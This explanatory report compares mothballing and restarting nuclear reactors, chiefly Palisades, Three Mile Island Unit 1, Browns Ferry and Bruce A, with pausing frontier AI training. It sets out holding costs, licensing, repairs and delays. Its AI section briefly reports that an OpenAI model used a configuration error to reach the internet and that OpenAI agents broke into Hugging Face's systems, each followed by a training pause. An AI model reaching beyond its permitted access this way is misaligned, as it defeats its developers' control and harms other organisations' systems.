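# What mothballed reactors, chip factories and particle accelerators show about pausing frontier AI

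## What does it mean to mothball a facility, and why compare that with pausing AI?

Mothballing a facility means shutting it down but preserving it so that it can start again. Owners do this with power stations, factories and research machines that they cannot currently use or run at a profit but may want later. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and some AI companies have argued for a temporary stop to the training of frontier models, the most capable AI models. In both cases, anyone who plans to restart must ask how much the wait will cost and how much will still work at the end of it.

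Restarts can vary widely. The Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan, which has one 805-megawatt reactor, shut down in May 2022 in what was meant to be a permanent closure, and workers removed its fuel within weeks. Holtec International, which had taken over the plant to decommission it, soon decided to restart it instead. More than four years after the closure, all 204 fuel assemblies were back in the reactor, but it had yet to produce power, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Inspections had found cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026).

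In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training 11 days later, having spent those days finding and closing security holes, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The training itself needed no repair. Training software regularly saves its state in checkpoints, which do not corrode as physical equipment can. Each checkpoint holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and whatever else the software needs to continue from the same point.

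The contrast makes AI look somewhat easier to mothball than it is, because it compares a whole power station with a file. An AI project also includes buildings, chips and power supplies, which can decay, and people, who can leave. To compare the two fairly, we need to know which kind of stop is meant.

### The range of stopped states

The table is based on power plants because the power industry has the most settled terms for stopping and preserving equipment. The return times are approximate.

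| State | What stays powered | Who stays employed | What decays | Time to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced output | Everything, at lower load | The full staff | Parts that wear when the load changes | Minutes to hours |
| Warm standby | The main systems | Most operators and maintenance crews | Little, if crews keep up their checks | Days to months |
| Cold standby | Monitoring, security and the equipment that protects idle parts | A small crew of caretakers and guards | Skills and qualifications first, equipment slowly | Months or years |
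| Closure with the equipment left in place | Whatever safety requires | Safety and security staff | Unprotected equipment, records, know-how | Years, if ever |
| Dismantling | Nothing, in the end | Demolition crews | The facility itself disappears | As long as building a new one |

An ordinary stop does not count as mothballing. About a quarter of US power plants can go from cold shutdown to full load within an hour, while some, especially coal and nuclear plants, need more than half a day, according to EIA's *About 25% of U.S. power plants can start up within an hour* (2020). Nor does running at reduced output avoid all harm. Engineers designed coal plants to run continuously at full load, and operators who run them low or switch them on and off have to protect the equipment, as EPRI Journal's *EPRI Guidance Helps Operators Bring Fossil Plants Online and Offline* explains. (EPRI is the Electric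 Power Research Institute, a research body that serves the power industry.)

In a longer stop, operators put the plant into lay-up, which means physically protecting idle equipment, for example by drying pipes or controlling the chemistry of the water left in them. A coal plant in warm standby may spend weeks or months in lay-up and still have to return quickly if other plants fail. EPRI Journal (2016) advises operators to keep checking the oil in pumps and motors and testing fans throughout, and to have a restart plan that specifies, for example, when to drain the protective chemicals.

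Cold standby saves most of those wages. Equipment can survive it well. EPRI Journal's *Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026) reports that long-term wet lay-up, with careful control of water chemistry, has kept reactors' steam supply systems sound for more than a decade. Staff expertise is harder to preserve. The same article names operator licensing and training as a frequent cause of restart delays, and warns that informal expertise and safety culture are difficult to rebuild once lost. Some costs also continue while a reactor is idle. The American Nuclear Society's *Why don't we "mothball" shutdown nuclear plants?* notes that an owner who wants to keep the operating licence must pay an annual fee, keep staff proficient and maintain a security force. It argues that the regulator would probably accept a much smaller staff, and cites the long shutdown of Browns Ferry, an Alabama plant that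 later ran again, as a possible precedent.

Palisades entered "cold shutdown" in November 2026 as a step toward restarting. The term refers to an operating mode of a fuelled reactor, with its coolant at atmospheric pressure and below 93 degrees Celsius, and is unrelated to cold standby.

Closing a plant but leaving its equipment in place can look much like cold standby, but the purpose is different. According to Power Magazine, US owners who close a reactor can dismantle it at once (DECON) or leave it in monitored storage for many years while its radioactivity falls (SAFSTOR). This storage prepares the plant for demolition, so the owner has no reason to spend money protecting a turbine that will be scrapped. Storage also keeps a restart possible, a side effect that is sometimes valuable. Power Magazine's *Palisades Nuclear Plant Moved to Operations Status, Ready to Receive Fuel* reports that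 the owner of Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, which closed in 2019, used a "safe store" method that made its planned restart more feasible.

The official labels depend on expectations. *Generation Deactivations*, from PJM, the company that runs the electricity grid in much of the eastern United States, defines a generator as mothballed if it is inactive for a defined period and expected to return, and as retired if it is not expected to return. By that definition, the Palisades plant was retired in 2022, but it is coming back. An owner's stated intention can change quickly without any change in the plant's physical condition.

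### Holding cost, restart cost and restart time

Three quantities describe any of these states. The *holding cost* is the yearly cost of keeping a stopped facility in a given state, including wages, power, licence fees, guards and chemicals. The *restart cost* is the one-off cost of returning it to operation. The *restart time* is the time from the decision to restart until normal operation.

If a stop lasts *t* years, its direct cost is roughly *h* × *t* + *R*(*t*), where *h* is the annual holding cost and *R*(*t*) is the cost of restarting after *t* years. The restart cost depends on *t* because decay continues during the stop. This formula leaves out whatever the facility would have earned or produced. That may well be the largest loss, and it keeps growing during the restart.

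The physical act of starting a facility accounts for little of its restart time. A reactor in working order needs perhaps a day, but Holtec first wrote to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about restarting the Palisades reactor in February 2023 and was still preparing at the end of November 2026. According to the NRC's page *Palisades Nuclear Plant*, Holtec had to win approval to restore the plant's operating licence terms, return its components to a safe condition, and make any repairs or upgrades that those terms require. Restart time therefore includes getting permission as well as making repairs, and an AI project halted under a treaty would presumably need permission too.

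Higher holding costs usually make a restart cheaper and faster. EPRI claims that relatively modest spending early in a shutdown can protect an option "worth billions of dollars under future market conditions". That may be right for some reactors, but EPRI Journal gives no figure for the modest spending, and the billions depend on future demand for the plant. If the plant is never needed again, the owner has wasted the money spent preserving it.

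### What a training run uses and what a halt would stop

A training run produces or improves an AI model over weeks or months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes that a frontier run needs many thousands of advanced AI chips. These sit in data centres that need large supplies of electricity and cooling. Engineers watch the run and deal with faults, and researchers choose the data and methods. The software includes the training code, the data and the checkpoints. In AI policy writing, *compute* means the stock of AI chips and the processing they can do.

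Developers train a model in stages. The longest and most expensive is pretraining, in which the model learns its basic abilities from a very large body of data (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Using the trained model to answer requests is called inference.

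In this report, a *halt* is a stop to frontier AI training, whether one developer chooses it or states agree on it. How much stops depends on the terms. In the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It also paused some inference inside its research clusters and checked each workload before letting it resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Because the run is described as "planned", it is unclear how much of it had happened before the hold, and the restart may have been closer to a late start than a resumption.

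Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took a narrower step that autumn by delaying the pretraining of its next model at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research continued, and dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to security and safety work, according to UA.News.

In the terms of the table, these pauses fall somewhere between reduced output and warm standby, because the companies kept their staff and used their chips for other work. Unlike a reactor, which has nothing to sell while it is off, an AI company can stop training and keep selling the use of its existing models. Even so, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" in August, and said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports. It gave no figure in either case.

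All of these pauses lasted only weeks. No frontier developer has yet stopped for years, let its training staff go and then tried to return. Operators of reactors have, which is the main reason to look at them.

### Who proposes a halt, and why some want a way back

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter that asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Later proposals call for longer pauses. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that regards human extinction as the likely result of AI's present course, want governments first to build the technical and legal means to stop AI development, which they call an Off Switch, and then to use it for a worldwide moratorium. The moratorium would last until the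 field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which they think may take decades. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, are among the more than two dozen people who wrote an October 2026 proposal. They told Nautilus for its article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that they have in mind a pause of about ten years, during which existing models would keep running.

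In November 2026, US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari also called for an urgent pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

The companies' position is more mixed. Anthropic said in June 2026 that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Yet he also wants the US government to be able to temporarily halt the development of advanced systems, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Amodei's views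 are compatible if he opposes a general stop but supports halting particular models.

The case for making a halt reversible depends on why people want to halt. If the danger is that developers cannot yet control what they are building, the reason for stopping lapses once they can. Stopping also means forgoing benefits, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. People who expect never to want the technology have much less use for a way to restart it. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), for example, calls for an outright ban now. On that view, money spent on staying ready to restart looks like a loophole.

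A project that stays ready to restart costs less to bring back when the halt ends, but a rival who can see that it is ready has reason to doubt that the halt will last.

The doubt matters more when competitors are close. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei considers even a six-week delay very substantial, because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With gaps that small, a rival would care a great deal whether a halted project needed two weeks or two years to restart.

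### How the three industries compare with AI

Reactors, chip factories and particle accelerators stop for different reasons, which affects what one can learn from each. Owners mostly close reactors because the plants lose money or governments want them shut. Often nobody plans to restart them, so owners miss the early period when preservation is cheapest. Reactor restarts therefore show the effects of neglect fairly well, and regulators publish much of the record. But restarting an AI project would probably be easier than these cases suggest if its owner had always intended to resume it.

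Chip makers idle factories when demand falls but they expect it to recover. Competitors keep improving their products in the meantime, so an idle factory can lose its value even if its machines stay in good condition. In this respect, an idle chip factory is more like an AI company that pauses while its competitors continue than a mothballed reactor or particle accelerator is.

Laboratories schedule long shutdowns to maintain and improve their particle accelerators, machines that speed up subatomic particles for research. The staff stay and work towards a known restart date. These are about the best conditions a long shutdown can have, and a halt with no agreed end would lack most of them.

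A reactor can also stay useful for much longer than a frontier AI model. Palisades began commercial operation in 1971, and Holtec expects it to run for at least another 30 years. A frontier model can fall behind its competitors within months, so even a perfectly preserved checkpoint may be worth little after a long halt if other developers kept training. It would lose far less value if everyone stopped.

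The three industries offer little evidence on distrust, since a power company does not normally feel threatened by the possibility that a neighbour's reactor will restart. The nearest precedents for that kind of distrust are nuclear programmes that states halted while they could still resume them.

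## What did it take to bring back Palisades and Three Mile Island Unit 1?

When Holtec decided to restart Palisades, no US company had brought back a power reactor that its owner had declared permanently closed. Constellation Energy has since begun restarting Three Mile Island Unit 1, and NextEra Energy has begun restarting Duane Arnold in Iowa. None of the owners had mothballed these plants, so the restarts give a rough idea of what it takes to bring back a reactor without that preparation.

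### A closure that was meant to last

Entergy, the previous owner of Palisades, announced in 2016 that it would close the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel loading under way for Palisades restart, Holtec announces* (2026). It stopped the reactor on 20 May 2022 and had removed the fuel by 10 June. On 28 June the operating licence passed to Holtec, whose usual business includes making storage casks for nuclear waste.

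The idea of restarting Palisades came up before the plant closed. According to The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New “Nuclear Golden Age”?*, Jigar Shah, who ran the federal Department of Energy's loan office, asked Holtec's chief executive, Kris Singh, whether he would consider reviving the plant instead of dismantling it. In March 2022, two months before the reactor stopped, Shah sent Singh an outline of the available subsidies and estimated that the plant would need as much as $1 billion of work. Holtec applied for federal money about a week after it took over the plant.

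Nobody had a strong reason to pay to preserve the plant that spring. Entergy was leaving, Holtec did not yet own it, and the government had only begun to discuss a loan.

### Undoing a permanent closure

A US owner that closes a reactor for good sends the NRC two certifications, one that the reactor has permanently stopped operating and one that its fuel has been permanently removed. The owner may then no longer run the reactor or put fuel in it. In exchange, the NRC lets the owner drop precautions that only a working reactor needs. At Palisades, it approved a smaller emergency organisation, less insurance, and technical specifications (the binding limits on how an owner may run a plant) written for an empty reactor. These changes save money during dismantling, but Holtec had to reverse them before it could restart the reactor.

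The NRC's rules set out no procedure for withdrawing the certifications, so Holtec and the regulator put one together from existing tools: exemptions, which excuse a plant from a particular rule, and amendments, which change the terms of its licence. The table lists the main requests, with dates from the NRC.

| Request | Holtec applied | NRC finished |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption allowing Holtec to withdraw the certifications | September 2023 | July 2025 |
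| Transfer of the licence to a company that would operate the plant | December 2023 | July 2025 |
| Operating licence terms and technical specifications | December 2023 | July 2025 |
| Full emergency plan | May 2024 | July 2025 |
| Repair of steam generator tubes | February 2025 | October 2025 |
| Changes to openings in the reactor vessel's lid | July 2025 | April 2026 |

The NRC handled most of these requests at the same time, along with an environmental review that ran from June 2024 to May 2025. The review took more effort than staff had expected, so the NRC pushed back several completion dates. The NRC also had to write a new inspection programme for restarts. Constellation and NextEra should find the approval process easier, because Holtec and the NRC have already worked out how to do it.

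World Nuclear News' *Holtec ready for Palisades to enter operational mode* reported that Holtec had proposed 25 August 2025 for the change of status. Holtec withdrew the certifications on that date, and Palisades was legally an operating plant again, almost 31 months after Holtec's first letter to the NRC about a restart. But the plant was not ready to operate, and another year passed before fuel went into the reactor.

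Three environmental groups sued over the exemption in November 2025, but a federal district court dismissed the case because only an appeals court may review such decisions, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Palisades* (2026). The court therefore did not rule on the exemption's merits.

The idle years also used up part of the licence. It expires in March 2031, and the NRC does not add back the time a reactor spends closed. If Palisades starts in early 2027, it will have about four years left. Holtec plans to apply for a 20-year extension, without which the restart makes little financial sense. The Department of Energy's *Palisades* page assumes the plant will run until at least 2051.

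If states agree to stop training AI but do not say who can authorise a restart, or on what evidence, they may have to work out a procedure when someone first asks to resume, as happened at Palisades. That took about two and a half years, even though the regulator was willing and the government wanted the plant back.

### The steam generators

Palisades is a pressurised water reactor, which keeps two bodies of water apart. One circulates through the core under high pressure, picking up heat and some radioactivity, then flows through thousands of narrow metal tubes inside two large vessels called steam generators. The heat boils clean water outside the tubes, and the steam drives the turbine. The tube walls must be thin enough to let heat through, but they also keep the radioactive water out of the steam. If a crack goes all the way through a wall, radioactive water leaks into the clean water.

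Steam generator tubes can corrode while idle if the water around them contains oxygen, or if deposits left by years of boiling hold corrosive chemicals against the metal. In wet lay-up, operators fill the steam generator with water, add a chemical such as hydrazine to remove oxygen, keep the water alkaline and cover it with nitrogen. In dry lay-up, they drain the steam generator and keep the inside dry. Both methods need regular checks for as long as the plant is idle.

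The NRC published its first notice of the inspection results in September 2024, more than two years after the closure. Inspectors had found defects in more than 1,000 tubes. Energy Central's *As work to restart Palisades nuclear plant continues, nearby residents have concerns* gives the same figure but dates the inspection to 2023. The later count was about 1,400.

The cause of the repairs is in dispute. Power Technology's *Holtec's Michigan nuclear plant set for restart* attributes them to a failure to follow standard maintenance procedures during the shutdown. If that is right, most of the neglect probably happened under Holtec, because Entergy held the licence for only 39 days after the reactor stopped and Holtec then held it for almost 27 months before the NRC's notice. Holtec applied for restart money early in that period, but in its defence, the plant was still officially being dismantled.

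The tubes may also have been in poor condition before the closure. Holtec's application for federal money listed a new steam generator, at half a billion dollars, as the most expensive item needed for a restart, according to RadWaste Monitor's *Expenses of Palisades restart detailed in FOIA trove shared by antinukers* (2023). The application came at least 11 months before the NRC's notice, so Holtec already had some reason to think it might need to replace one. Its repair crews later removed what Holtec called "accumulated corrosive species" from the steam side, and such deposits usually build up during operation. The idle years probably worsened damage that had begun earlier. Comparing the 2024 results with the last inspection before closure would be the best way to tell how much of the damage occurred before and after the closure.

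Holtec chose to repair the tubes by sleeving, which means fixing a shorter metal tube inside the damaged one to bridge the crack. The NRC asked two rounds of questions and took more than eight months to approve the method. Sleeving avoided the cost of a new steam generator, but the repaired tubes will need close monitoring. In March 2026 Holtec's assessment found "reasonable assurance" that the steam generators would meet their performance criteria over the next operating cycle. Holtec plans to run the plant for decades, so it will have to show this repeatedly.

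Critics see problems beyond the tubes. The Nation reports that some residents, and at least one former senior employee of the plant, question whether it will be safe or profitable. Three Mile Island Alert, an anti-nuclear group in Pennsylvania, points to a filing in which Holtec conceded that some welding did not meet the usual engineering code. Holtec asked the NRC for relief, which is permission to use an alternative to the code. The group calls that request unprecedented and a threat to the project. The NRC was evidently willing to consider such alternatives, since by April 2026 it had finished reviewing four of the six recent relief requests on its Palisades page.

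Some important parts lasted well. Holtec's 50-year inspection found no abnormal wear in the system of steel cables, called tendons, that compresses the concrete containment building around the reactor. But the reactor also needs intact tubes, and some had cracked, so much of the restart cost depended on whichever parts had aged worst.

### Staff, routines and a tilted fuel assembly

Holtec had never operated a reactor. By March 2025 it had about 600 full-time employees and 1,000 specialised contractors at Palisades, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE releases $56.7M in second round of Palisades loan funding* (2025). Operators had to train and qualify again. Between August 2025 and February 2026 Holtec asked the NRC three times for exemptions from its rules on working hours, which suggests it was short of qualified people or time.

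Hiring people did not restore all the plant's routines. *Holtec Postponed Its IPO* (Moltzen, 2026) describes NRC findings from early 2026, when workers were upgrading fuel-handling equipment in a pit connected to the reactor. Holtec had based its radiation precautions on an earlier survey that never measured the pit's floor. When a technician measured it, contamination was 13 times the level at which work should have stopped. Workers in the pit wore respirators, but those in the area above were not required to. The air in that area also exceeded its stop-work limit, and nobody evacuated or warned the workers there.

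The NRC placed these violations in its lowest category of safety significance and found no sign that anyone's radiation dose had come close to the legal limits. The violations still show that a facility's old procedures may no longer suit it when people return to restart it. Inspectors concluded that the plant's established procedures no longer dealt adequately with its changed conditions.

Crews began loading fuel on 30 August 2026, and Holtec (2026) announced it the next day. On 21 September, the company disclosed that one fuel assembly had tilted after the fuel-handling machine released it. The company had recently installed and tested that machine for the restart. Holtec stopped loading, began an investigation and prepared another licence amendment to cover its method of retrieving the assembly. World Nuclear News reports that Holtec's engineers and suppliers designed, built and delivered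 a special retrieval machine in two weeks.

Crews had loaded the rest of the fuel and closed the reactor vessel by 30 November, when Holtec announced that the reactor was in cold shutdown mode. They still had to finish other work, test the control and safety systems, and heat and pressurise the coolant before they could start a nuclear chain reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise power in stages.

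### The restart dates that Holtec missed

Holtec first aimed to restart Palisades in October 2025. In March 2025 it spoke of restarting at the end of that year. It later expected to reconnect the plant to the grid by the end of February 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Holtec submits partial construction permit application for SMRs at Palisades* (2026). By April it said only that Palisades would restart "when the plant is ready for long-term operations", according to the society's *Holtec hits milestones in Palisades restart, new reactor projects* (2026).

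Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Palisades in late October 2026 and thought it might restart as soon as the end of November, according to Carmody and Smith's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026). Combs's *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year* (2026) reports a forecast of a restart before the end of the year. Holtec's own statement that week gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Holtec Gives No Palisades Restart Date Despite Wright's Forecast* (2026).

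| Date given for restart | State of the plant at that date |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | The NRC approved the tube repairs on 30 October, and the reactor held no fuel |
| End of 2025 | The NRC was still reviewing repairs to welds and the reactor vessel's lid |
| End of February 2026 | Repairs continued, and Holtec had just filed two more relief requests |
| No date, from April 2026 | Major projects ended by early July, and fuel loading began on 30 August |
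| End of November 2026, the earliest date given by Wright | Cold shutdown mode, with testing still to come |

The February date looks especially unrealistic. Holtec filed the two extra relief requests on 20 February, about a week before the reactor was supposed to be back on the grid, and the NRC did not expect to rule on them until May. More than 5,000 smaller tasks remained in early July, after the last major projects had ended, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026).

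Holtec had a reason to announce early dates, because lenders, politicians and customers were waiting for the plant. But it also kept finding more work to do. Workers can't thoroughly inspect the inside of a system until they have opened and cleaned it, and an unexpected repair at a nuclear plant may need its own approval. Estimates made before the main inspections were therefore likely to be too short. Singh told the Financial Times that Palisades has a contract to supply a customer with power by March 2027, and that he expected the plant to restart before then.

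### Who is paying for Palisades

The Department of Energy closed a $1.52 billion loan to Holtec for Palisades in September 2024. At first, Holtec could use it only for restoration and maintenance, and not for refuelling or producing power until the environmental review was complete, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE OKs $1.5B loan for “restoration and maintenance” at Palisades*. The $1.52 billion is the most Holtec can borrow under the loan, and the department pays it out in stages. The fifth payment brought the total paid out to $335 million, at a time when Holtec still hoped to restart the reactor in late 2025.

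The state of Michigan gave another $300 million. The federal Department of Agriculture awarded about $1.3 billion to two power cooperatives, Wolverine and Hoosier, which have agreed to buy the plant's entire output for more than 20 years. The American Nuclear Society's *Will Palisades be the “comeback kid”?* puts the total secured for the project at more than $3.1 billion, roughly the sum of these three awards. That total overstates the cost of the restart because the cooperatives' grants help them pay for electricity.

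A Holtec spokesman quoted in Breakthrough Energy's *New horizons for nuclear power on the banks of Lake Michigan* gives a better guide. He listed the federal loan, $300 million from the state and $400–500 million of Holtec's own money, which total $2.2–2.3 billion, or about $2,700–2,900 per kilowatt of capacity. This planned funding is already more than twice what Shah suggested in 2022, and the final bill may be higher after more than a year of delay.

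Delay also costs money. Beyond Nuclear (2023), a group that opposes the restart and calls the subsidies bailouts, reports that Holtec estimated in its application that power sales would bring in nearly half a billion dollars a year. On that estimate, the 13 months between the first target and the end of November 2026 cost Holtec about half a billion dollars in sales, before subtracting operating costs. The same application lists a similar price for a new steam generator, although fitting one would also have caused a long delay.

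The project also depends heavily on a longer licence. By this estimate, four years of sales would bring in at most $2 billion, which is less than the planned cost of the restart, even before operating costs.

To raise more money from investors, Holtec filed in July to sell shares to the public (Holtec, 2026). The price range it later gave would have raised $750–900 million for the whole company. It postponed the sale on 17 September, citing weak confidence in new share offerings. *Holtec suspends IPO plans* (Tracey, 2026) links the decision to investors' waning enthusiasm for AI data centres, whose expected demand for electricity has made old reactors look valuable again.

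### Three Mile Island Unit 1 and the problem of the grid

Three Mile Island Unit 1 shut down on 20 September 2019 because it was losing money. The 1979 accident wrecked the neighbouring Unit 2, which will stay closed. In September 2024 Constellation announced that it would spend $1.6 billion to reopen the 835-megawatt Unit 1 as the Crane Clean Energy Center. Microsoft agreed to buy the plant's power for 20 years to match the electricity its data centres use. In November 2025 the Department of Energy agreed to lend Constellation $1 billion for the work.

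Constellation first aimed to restart Unit 1 in 2028, but in June 2025 it moved the target up to 2027. It had several advantages over Holtec. It already ran the largest fleet of reactors in the United States, and the plant had received new steam generators in 2009, only ten years before it closed. The way the plant was stored after closure also helped. At about $1,900 per kilowatt, the planned cost is roughly two-thirds of the planned funding at Palisades. This comparison slightly favors Constellation because Holtec's figure comes from later in its project, after more problems had appeared.

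The grid connection was also an obstacle to a return in 2027. A power station needs the right to send a given amount of electricity into the grid, and the lines and transformers around it must be able to carry that amount safely. Under PJM's rules, the owner of a closed station loses its rights after a year unless it applies to use them again. PJM can then offer the spare capacity to other projects, and it no longer plans the network around the old station's output.

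When Constellation wanted to restart Crane, the grid needed upgrades that could have limited the plant's output until 2030. The reactor might then have run for up to three years without being able to sell all the power it could produce. Lay-up could not have prevented this, even if it had kept all the equipment in perfect condition, because the surrounding network changed while the plant was closed.

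Holtec also had to restore the Palisades switchyard, where the plant's electricity enters the transmission network. An AI company that gave up a large power supply during a long halt could face a similar problem, even if it had preserved its chips and buildings.

Duane Arnold, a smaller reactor of about 600 megawatts, closed in August 2020 when a windstorm damaged its cooling towers, a couple of months before NextEra had planned to shut it. In October 2025 Google agreed to buy most of its power for 25 years, and NextEra said it expected to restart the plant in early 2029. The restart also depended on the site's grid connection, which NextEra had intended to use for solar power, so federal regulators had to let it reassign the rights to the reactor.

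### The two restarts compared

The costs in this table are planned costs divided by generating capacity. The restart times run from Holtec's first letter to the NRC in February 2023 for Palisades, and from Constellation's announcement in September 2024 for Three Mile Island Unit 1.

| | Palisades | Three Mile Island Unit 1 (Crane) |
|---|---|---|
| Years closed | 4.5 by the end of November 2026 | About 8, if it restarts in 2027 |
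| Planned cost per kilowatt | About $2,700–2,900 | About $1,900 |
| Planned restart time | About 2 years 8 months | About 4 years at first, later about 3 |
| Actual restart time | 3 years 10 months by the end of November 2026, and unfinished | Unfinished |
| What set the pace | Licensing until August 2025, then repairs and testing | Grid upgrades, for a return to full output |

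## What does it cost to keep a reactor idle for years and then use it?

The owners of Palisades and Three Mile Island Unit 1 gave up on their reactors and later changed their minds. Other owners have left reactors idle for a decade or more but kept the licence, or at least the option to restart them, as with one reactor in Alabama, two in Ontario and almost all of Japan's after 2011. These cases are better evidence of holding costs than Palisades, because somebody was paying to keep the option open.

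### Browns Ferry Unit 1

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, shut down all five of its reactors in 1985, including three at Browns Ferry in Alabama. It restarted Browns Ferry Unit 2 in 1991 and Unit 3 in 1995, but its board didn't approve restarting Unit 1 until May 2002. The plan allowed five years and about $1.8 billion, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Construction/Modifications Lessons Learned/Best Practices* (2007). Unit 1 restarted on 22 May 2007, 22 years after it shut down.

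Unlike Holtec at Palisades, TVA finished on time and close to its budget. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Unit 1 Operating Issues* (2008) puts the total cost at about $1.84 billion, an unaudited figure from TVA's accounts. TVA's annual report gave an overrun of about $90 million, or 5%, and attributed it partly to preparations for raising the reactor's output, according to the Associated Press (2007). Using either source's figures, the restart cost about $1,600 per kilowatt. The figure for Palisades is $2,700–2,900, but part of the difference is inflation since 2007.

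The money paid for rebuilding most of the plant. Jeffrey Merrifield, a commissioner at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had toured Unit 1 before TVA decided to restart it and remembered it as "a good museum piece". Unit 2, separated from it only by a line in the concrete floor, looked far more modern. TVA's managers explained in the NRC's *Briefing on Browns Ferry Unit 1 Restart* (2007) that their policy was to replace old equipment instead of making an engineering case for keeping it. Workers replaced most of the piping and all the cable in the drywell, the enclosure around the reactor vessel, and installed larger pumps to feed water to the reactor. TVA had estimated that design and construction would take 16.5 million hours, or roughly 8,000 years of full-time work for one person.

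Some of this work was needed for reasons other than decay. TVA wanted Unit 1 to match its two neighbours, so it added the upgrades they had received since their own restarts and some that it planned to give them over the following five years. The NRC also sends letters and bulletins to reactor owners when it finds a problem that several plants may share. Owners of running reactors deal with these as they arrive, but TVA had to settle all the outstanding ones before Unit 1 could restart.

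TVA and the NRC reached an early agreement on what that would involve. TVA listed the open issues and its plan for each in December 2002, and the NRC endorsed the list in August 2003. NRC staff then spent about 60,000 hours on licensing and inspection, but they worked from known requirements, unlike at Palisades.

Unit 1 had five scrams, or sudden shutdowns, in the first six months after its restart, and the NRC placed it under closer oversight. The watchdog's 2008 review attributed the scrams to errors in the original design and construction, a fitting that workers installed badly during the restart, and an earlier fault that staff had misdiagnosed. In one case, a wooden support was missing, and a tube rubbed against a metal hanger until the tube had a hole. The review attributed none of the scrams to corrosion during the idle years. Replacing old equipment had evidently introduced at least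 one new fault, and the tests before start-up had missed several old ones.

### Bruce A: what lay-up costs and what it cannot repair

Ontario Hydro, then the province's power company, shut down the four reactors of the Bruce A plant between 1995 and 1998 to concentrate on its other reactors. Its successor kept the four in lay-up, and a private company, Bruce Power, took over the plant and the lay-up costs in 2001.

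The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *The Bruce Power Refurbishment Agreement* (2007) gives an unusually detailed estimate of lay-up costs. The estimate is for the neighbouring four-reactor Bruce B plant, which Bruce Power might have needed to lay up from 2019 to 2036. It came to C$2.6 billion over 17 years, including wages for 344 staff, or about C$38 million and 86 people per reactor each year. The total probably includes decades of inflation, so the cost in 2005 money would be lower. The government's technical advisers also thought 344 was an unreasonably high number of staff.

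A cheaper form of lay-up was available. Ontario's energy ministry told the auditor that Bruce Power could ask the nuclear regulator for permission to remove the fuel and water, dry the systems and seal the reactor building. A few caretakers would run the heating and a little other equipment. The auditor asked why nobody had considered this for the other reactors already laid up at customers' expense, if it would save so much. Bruce Power might have been paying for more readiness than it needed.

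Bruce Power restarted Units 3 and 4 in 2003 and 2004 for C$720 million, or about C$480 per kilowatt. It kept their worn major components, so by 2005 it was planning to install new steam generators in Unit 4 in 2007 and expected Unit 3 to reach the end of its operating life in about 2009.

For Units 1 and 2, it chose a full refurbishment that would let them run another 25 years. Workers replaced the steam generators and the fuel channels, the tubes that hold the uranium fuel in this Canadian type of reactor. Engineering News-Record's *Canadian Operator Seeks Expansion While Refurbishing* reports 32 steam generators across the four reactors, so each presumably has eight.

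| | Planned in 2005 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of restarting Units 1 and 2 | C$2.75 billion | C$4.80 billion |
| Return to service | 2009 and early 2010 | October 2012 |
| Time from agreement to return | About 4 years | 7 years |

The Financial Accountability Office of Ontario's *An Assessment of the Financial Risks of the Nuclear Refurbishment Plan* puts the actual cost at about C$3,200 per kilowatt, 75% over budget. TransCanada (2013), a part-owner of the plant, reported the return dates.

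Few people involved expected an overrun of that size. In 2005 a consultant put the likely cost at C$2.5 billion, with only a 10% chance of it reaching C$2.8 billion. The government's advisers thought an overrun was unlikely, partly because fixed-price contracts covered more than 70% of the work. With the work about 60% complete, Bruce Power still expected to finish close to the planned dates, according to World Nuclear News' *Bruce restart project on schedule, but costs rise*. Robotics problems raised the cost in 2008, as Power Magazine reports, and a fault in a non-nuclear system delayed Unit 2 again in 2012.

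Ontario did worse at its Pickering plant, where two reactors returned to service in 2003 and 2005. One cost 2.7 times its budget and the other almost five times, according to the Financial Accountability Office.

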